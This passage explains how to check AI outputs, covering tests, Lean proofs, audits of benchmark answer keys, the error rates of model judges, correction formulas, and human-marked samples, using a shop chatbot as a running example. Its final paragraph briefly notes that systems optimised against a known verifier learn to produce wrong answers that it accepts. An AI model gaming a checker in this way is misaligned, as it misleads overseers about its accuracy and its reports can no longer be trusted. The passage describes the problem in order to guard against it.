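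Python's own syntax check catches all these errors without running the code. It shows only whether the code is valid Python, so Fetanat also ran the programs on tests. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge approved at least one answer on 96% of problems. Requiring valid syntax as well reduced this to 67%, and only 28% of problems had an answer that passed the tests.

That last figure makes the model look worse than it is, because some of the tests required a function name that wasn't in the question. In a separate run with the original Qwen model, supplying the names raised the share of those problems with a passing answer from 12% to 79%. A failed test shows that the program didn't do what the test required, but deciding whether the question also required it takes judgement.

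Tests also work for tasks other than writing code. In *OpenComputer* (2026), AI agents carried out 120 tasks in ordinary software. A program that inspected the final state of the application agreed with human verdicts on 113 of them, while a model judge agreed on 95. Some mistakes, such as typing two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones, were hard to see on the screen but easy to detect in the underlying data.

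If a model writes the checking program, it may introduce new mistakes. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested such programs on 1,566 cases that they should have accepted. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected 545 (35%), and those written by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 480 (31%). A developer who treats every failed test as a wrong answer could therefore reject many correct answers.

### Proving it

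Formal proofs leave the least room for error in checking. A mathematician or a model writes the statement and every step of its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks, so the program rejects a faulty step even when the author and a second model share the false belief behind it.

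The formal statement may still not match the original question. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom in which a researcher enters a problem in ordinary language, a model translates it into Lean and writes the proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. The checker has no access to what the researcher meant, so it can't detect a bad translation. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. The software company noze said of them, in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), that a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the right question.

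An error in a formal statement can be easy to miss. Suppose a developer wants a proof that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output always be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so it would have a valid proof despite being useless. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

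For the headphones reply, the shop could write its returns policy as formal rules and prove that "30 days from delivery" follows from them. This would settle whether the agent applied the rules correctly, but not whether the rules match what the shop promised its customers. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) argues that in practical uses of proof, such as checking security policies, the laborious human work is in making the formal statement match what people intend. The reader adds that easier proofs should help close the gap between the two, because people can revise a statement and prove it again with little effort.

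## What can a developer conclude from auditing another system's answers?

Suppose the shop has bought a chatbot from a supplier and has 10,000 of its replies on file. A verifier can help the manager choose which replies a person should read, decide whether to send a particular reply, and estimate how often the chatbot is wrong. To choose replies for review, she only needs a verifier that ranks wrong replies ahead of right ones. To decide whether to send a reply, she needs the probability that it is correct, given that this chatbot wrote it. She can estimate the error rate even with a verifier that often misjudges single replies, as long as she knows how often it accepts this chatbot's wrong replies and rejects its right ones.

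### Finding the answers a person should check

Ranking answers is the least demanding use of the scores, because a person makes the final decision. A false alarm wastes some of that person's reading time, and it doesn't matter if every score is too low.

Developers can use model rankings to find mistakes in answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses a method from school testing that estimates each test-taker's ability, and how performance on each question varies with ability, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It applies the method to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Some questions ask for the right option and others for the best of several responses. Stronger models normally match the answer key more often than weaker ones, but they tend to match it less often when the key is wrong.

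The researchers describe each question by a curve:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The curve starts at c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. The researchers first estimated every model's ability, then fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the curve with d = 0 fits better, meaning that matches become rarer as ability rises, the method flags the question.

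The audit flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions that remained after filtering. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (they had no single best answer), compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. In one flagged case, the preferred response in the answer key said that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. At these rates, a person who reviewed only the flagged questions, which are under 5% of the total, would find somewhat more than half of the bad ones.

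The method needs many models because a single verifier that disagrees with the answer key may be wrong. Of the 100 most suspicious questions, 98% were mislabelled when the method used all 114 models, compared with 71% when it used seven, not counting subjective questions. The strongest models provide most of the evidence, though. Ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, with 79% of the top 874 mislabelled or subjective.

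The method can't distinguish a faulty answer key from a false belief that strong models share. It flagged six of 165 graduate-level science questions whose answers experts had checked. On those six, the weaker models seem to have guessed while the stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong option. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were bad after reading other models' arguments, so the 81% partly measures agreement among models. The researchers therefore treat the flagged questions as a queue for human review and don't change the labels automatically.

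Developers can also use the flagged questions to audit models. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score responses, agreed with the answer key on 78% of the flagged preference questions, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the faulty labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

A single very strong model can sometimes expose errors in an answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, checking their answers against solutions from the experts who contributed the problems. GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have got several wrong, but when the experts looked more closely, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in all of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

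The answers were hard to guess, so a disagreement meant that either the model or the expert had probably made a mistake. If the model is almost always right, it makes sense to recheck the expert's solution. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only 27 of the problems, so a disagreement with it would be much weaker evidence that the expert was wrong.

New translations have no answer key. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three models translate 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked 3,000 of the translations for errors by majority vote, using a published human translation as a reference. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, marked 500 of these and found errors in 190. The panel caught 185 of the 190, or 97.4%. It also flagged 102 translations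 that Metzger considered acceptable, so only 64.5% of its flags were right.

A reviewer who wants to miss very few errors might accept that trade. The panel's severity ratings also help the reviewer decide which translations to check first. Metzger found some error in the translation 95% of the time when the panel rated an error major, but only 44% of the time when it rated one minor. If the shop used the panel to block translations automatically, it would lose a third of the acceptable ones. Metzger deliberately filled the set of 500 with difficult cases, so ordinary translations would give different rates.

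Auditing is more useful when nobody has translated the passage before. To test this case, Metzger had the same three models score each translation from 0 to 100 without showing them the human version, then ranked the 3,000 translations by their average score. The table shows what a reviewer would find by starting with the lowest-scoring translations.

| Share reviewed | Major errors caught | Reviewed translations with a major error |
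|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 82% |
| 10% | 82% | 56% |
| 20% | 95% | 33% |

The same three models had also decided which errors counted as major, so these figures partly measure the models' agreement with themselves. Against Metzger's own labels, the AUROC for major errors fell from 0.97 to 0.92, which is still high. A panel of models about as capable as the translators reached only 0.79.

A reviewer can choose which passages to check without reading the translations. Metzger estimates that reviewing the fifth of passages with the rarest and least formulaic Pali would catch 49% of the major errors. This method finds hard passages but doesn't measure how well they were translated. Adding it to the strong panel's scores made the ranking slightly worse.

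Mistakes in scientific papers can be much harder to find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used models to create 713 flawed versions of machine learning papers, each with one planted error that undermined one of the paper's main claims. Five models then each listed up to ten suspicious passages per version, most serious first. GPT-5 did best, but its list included the planted error in only 39.1% of cases. Its first three passages included the error in 19.2% of cases, so a reviewer who read only those would have missed about half of the errors GPT-5 found.

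The test is deliberately hard. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro planted the errors, and Xi and colleagues discarded those that the planting model judged too easy or could find again. Only about 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained. The models also date from 2025, so the results probably understate how well current models find ordinary mistakes. Every version contained a planted error, so the test can't show how often a model would report an error in a sound paper.

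A ranking can also fail when it mixes several authors' answers. If the verifier scores the support agent's replies lower because of her informal wording, her correct replies may fill the top of the queue, above the chatbot's mistakes. The manager can avoid this by ranking each author's replies separately and dividing the reviewing time between the two rankings.

### Sending or blocking a single answer

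False alarms matter more when nobody reviews the verdict. The table shows how a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones would judge 1,000 answers from each of four authors.

| Author's accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Rejections that are right | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 280 | 82% | 82% |
| 80% | 80 | 140 | 64% | 92% |
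| 95% | 95 | 35 | 27% | 98% |
| 99% | 99 | 7 | 7% | 99.7% |

The verifier rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones in every row, but its rejections go from mostly right to mostly wrong as the author's accuracy rises. At those rates, a rejection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 7. For the author who is 60% accurate, the odds rise from 2:3 to 14:3. For the author who is 95% accurate, they rise only from 1:19 to 7:19. With this verifier, a rejected answer is more likely to be right than wrong once its author is more than 87.5% accurate.

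The table probably overstates the verifier's performance in the lower rows, since verifiers tend to miss more of a skilled author's mistakes. If this verifier accepted 80% of the wrong answers from the author who is 95% accurate, it would reject 95 correct answers and only 10 wrong ones, so under 10% of its rejections would be right.

Physics benchmarks provide a real case in which most rejections of a strong model's answers were mistaken. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined four problem sets, focusing on the questions where graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. Physicists reviewed all 250 of these questions and sorted them by what had gone wrong.

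| Set of problems | Faulty question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was at fault on 12 of the 250 questions, or about 5%. In one PHYBench problem, the answer key listed the tension in a rope as √6P/18, and the model answered P/(3√6). These are equal, but the grader compared how the expressions were written and gave the model no credit.

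The low figure reflects grading errors as well as the author's high accuracy. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics used rule-based graders with poor true acceptance rates, meaning they often rejected correct answers. Making several attempts didn't help, because a faulty answer key rejects the right answer every time.

Whether to block an answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as how likely it is. For the author who is 95% accurate, the verifier in the first table blocks 95 correct answers to stop 35 wrong ones. Blocking them is worthwhile only if sending a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. A wrong dose in medical advice would easily meet that condition, but a slightly wrong delivery estimate might not, in which case the shop would do better to send the reply or have a person check it.

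The same reasoning applies to a numerical confidence score. If a wrong reply does nine times as much harm as withholding a correct one, the manager should send only replies with more than a 90% chance of being correct. She can't assume that a score of 0.9 from a ready-made tool such as Cleanlab's means a 90% chance until she has compared the tool's scores with replies from the same chatbot that have been marked for correctness.

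### Estimating how often the system is wrong

If the manager is choosing between suppliers, she wants to know what share of each chatbot's replies are correct, and she may not need a decision about any particular reply. The share that the verifier accepts can differ from the share that are correct, because the verifier accepts some wrong replies and rejects some correct ones.

Let a be the chatbot's accuracy, TAR the true acceptance rate and FAR the false acceptance rate. The verifier's overall acceptance rate is then

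acceptance rate = a × TAR + (1 − a) × FAR.

The right-hand side equals FAR + a × (TAR − FAR). Subtracting FAR from both sides and dividing by TAR − FAR gives

a = (acceptance rate − FAR) / (TAR − FAR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common something is from the results of an imperfect test.

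*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same acceptance rates, 90% for correct answers and 30% for wrong ones, to show what happens without the correction. The verifier's overall acceptance rate overstates an author's accuracy when that accuracy is below 75% and understates it when it is above. For example, the verifier accepts 54% of answers from an author who is right 40% of the time, and 87% from one who is right 95% of the time, so a real difference of 55 percentage points appears as 33. This fits the earlier finding that judges overrate weaker models.

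The formula recovers both accuracies exactly if the rates are right. For the stronger author, it gives (0.87 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.95. Nearly three quarters of the verifier's rejections of this author's answers are mistaken, but the estimate can still be accurate because the formula accounts for those mistakes.

### Borrowing the rates from another author

Measuring TAR and FAR requires answers that people have marked, and it's tempting to reuse the rates from an earlier audit. Suppose the new chatbot is right 80% of the time. The verifier still accepts 90% of its correct replies, but it accepts 50% of its wrong ones instead of 30%. The acceptance rate is

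0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.82.

If the manager assumes the old false acceptance rate of 30%, she gets

(0.82 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.87.

The true figure is 80%. The uncorrected acceptance rate was 2 points too high, and the correction increased the error to 7 points. Checking more replies with the verifier won't help, because the problem is the borrowed rate.

When only the false acceptance rate is wrong, the size of the error is

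(1 − a) × (real FAR − assumed FAR) / (TAR − assumed FAR).

In this case, the estimate is too high by 0.20 × 0.20 / 0.60, or about 7 points. The denominator measures how well the verifier is supposed to separate correct answers from wrong ones. If it were 0.20 instead of 0.60, the same mistake about the false acceptance rate would make the estimate 20 points too high.

Borrowed rates can also reverse a comparison. Suppose one supplier's chatbot is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 30% of its mistakes, so the formula correctly gives 80%. A second supplier's chatbot is right 78% of the time, but the verifier accepts half of its mistakes. If the manager used 30% for both, they would estimate the second chatbot's accuracy at 85% and choose the less accurate chatbot.

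This happens with real models too. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows each judge's TAR − FAR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts contain no information.

| Subject | Judge | Gemma's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
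| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were far worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A Gemma judge favouring a Gemma author can't fully explain this, because Mistral Large was also worse at marking Gemma's answers. When Fiedler used the same rates for both authors, one comparison in biology, the harder subject, ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In mathematics, the rates were more similar and the estimates were more reliable.

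Lee and colleagues defend reusing the rates, provided that the verifier's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. The formula is then sound even if the new author is more or less accurate than the old one. But Fiedler's figures show that this condition can fail badly, as do the experiments in which verifiers missed more mistakes by strong authors or by models like themselves. An auditor can't tell whether the condition holds for a new supplier without marking some of that supplier's answers.

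### Marking a random sample

A developer can remedy this by having people mark a random sample of the audited system's own answers. If the manager draws 200 of the chatbot's 10,000 replies at random and staff check them against the policy, she has an unbiased estimate of the chatbot's accuracy without using the verifier. The verifier can then make that estimate more precise.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general method, prediction-powered inference, as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. Fiedler tests a version called PPI++:

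estimate = marked accuracy + λ × (acceptance rate over all replies − acceptance rate in the sample)

Suppose staff find that 79% of the 200 sampled replies are correct. The verifier accepts 81% of the sample but 82% of all the replies. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly too few correct replies, so the formula raises the estimate a little. The weight λ depends on how closely the verifier's verdicts follow the human marks. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct replies and 50% of incorrect ones, the best value of λ is about 0.43, and the estimate is 79% + 0.43 × 1%, or 79.4%.

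This method doesn't depend on rates from another author. If the verifier's verdicts are unrelated to the marks, λ is close to zero and the estimate is the accuracy on the marked answers. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% confidence intervals from PPI++ contained the true value about 95% of the time across the full range of judge quality.

The table applies the standard formulas to the example, in which the chatbot's real accuracy is 80%. The 95% margins of error cover only chance variation.

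| Method | Average estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's acceptance rate | 82% | ±0.8 points |
| Correction with a borrowed FAR of 30% | 87% | ±1.3 points |
| Correction with rates from the 200 marked replies | 80% | ±12 points |
| 200 marked replies alone | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ with the same 200 replies | 80% | ±5.1 points |

The two methods that use no marks from this chatbot have the smallest margins of error, but their averages are wrong. Those margins don't account for the possibility that the verifier scores this chatbot's answers differently from other authors' answers, so a narrow margin is not evidence that an estimate is right.

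The gain from PPI++ is small here. Running the verifier on 10,000 replies narrows the margin of error about as much as marking 40 more replies by hand would. A better verifier, one that accepted 98% of correct replies and 5% of wrong ones, would make the 200 hand-marked replies as informative as nearly 1,200. A developer with a mediocre verifier may find it cheaper to mark more replies by hand.

The third row uses rates that are right on average, but it does worse than ignoring the verifier. The sample contains only about 40 wrong replies, so the measured false acceptance rate is imprecise, and dividing by TAR − FAR (0.40 here) magnifies the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues note that their correction is more precise than marking alone only in some conditions. In their example, about 200 marked answers are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, but the verifier has a false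 acceptance rate of 30% and accepts 30% of the answers, which implies an accuracy of zero. For a system that is right 80% of the time, their method would need roughly 560 marked answers for an interval of that width, compared with about 250 for marking alone.

The correction is more useful for monitoring a system over time. Suppose the manager has measured the rates of 90% and 50% precisely for this chatbot. Customers then start asking harder questions, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. If the rates stay the same, the acceptance rate drops from 82% to 74%, and the formula gives (0.74 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.60. PPI++ with the old sample would give 80% + 0.43 × (74% − 82%), or about 77%, because most of the estimate still comes from marks on the easier questions. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula for this reason. The advantage disappears if the verifier also misses more mistakes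 on harder questions, and the manager would need new marks to find out whether it does.

For ratings instead of verdicts, the equivalent correction is the fixed adjustment described earlier for essay marks. The sample size it needs depends on what is being marked. Kucia and colleagues found that detecting a bias in marks for content and organisation typically took many more human-marked essays than detecting one in marks for grammar.

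### Which answers to mark

The manager shouldn't estimate the error rate from the replies at the top of her review queue, because the verifier put them there as likely to be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes that most prediction-powered methods assume that sampling doesn't depend on earlier results. If the manager keeps marking replies similar to those already found wrong, she needs a method that allows for this dependence.

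A developer can check more of the suspicious replies and still estimate the overall error rate if she records how she chose them. Metzger's sample of 3,000 Pali translations included the 500 with the highest risk scores and 500 from each of five groups that covered the rest. The panel found errors in 18.1% of the sample. After weighting each group by its share of all the translations, Metzger estimated that 12.2% of them contained errors. Even among the lowest-risk translations, the panel found errors in 10%, though most were minor.

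The human marks can be wrong too, and their errors will affect the estimate. Even the experts who supplied Chandra and colleagues' physics problems made errors in their own solutions. Rechecking replies where the verifier and the staff disagree helps, as long as the manager rechecks disagreements in both directions. If staff recheck only the replies they marked wrong, the estimated accuracy can only go up. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only rejected answers in the four sets above, so their review couldn't reveal wrong answers that the graders had accepted.

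The measured rates apply to the chatbot as it was when the manager drew the sample. If the supplier updates the chatbot, its accuracy and the kinds of mistakes it makes can both change. Authors who optimise their answers for a known verifier also make its score less reliable, because they learn to produce wrong answers that it accepts. In either case, a rising acceptance rate could mean that the chatbot has improved or that its mistakes have become harder for the verifier to detect. The manager needs a new random sample to tell which.
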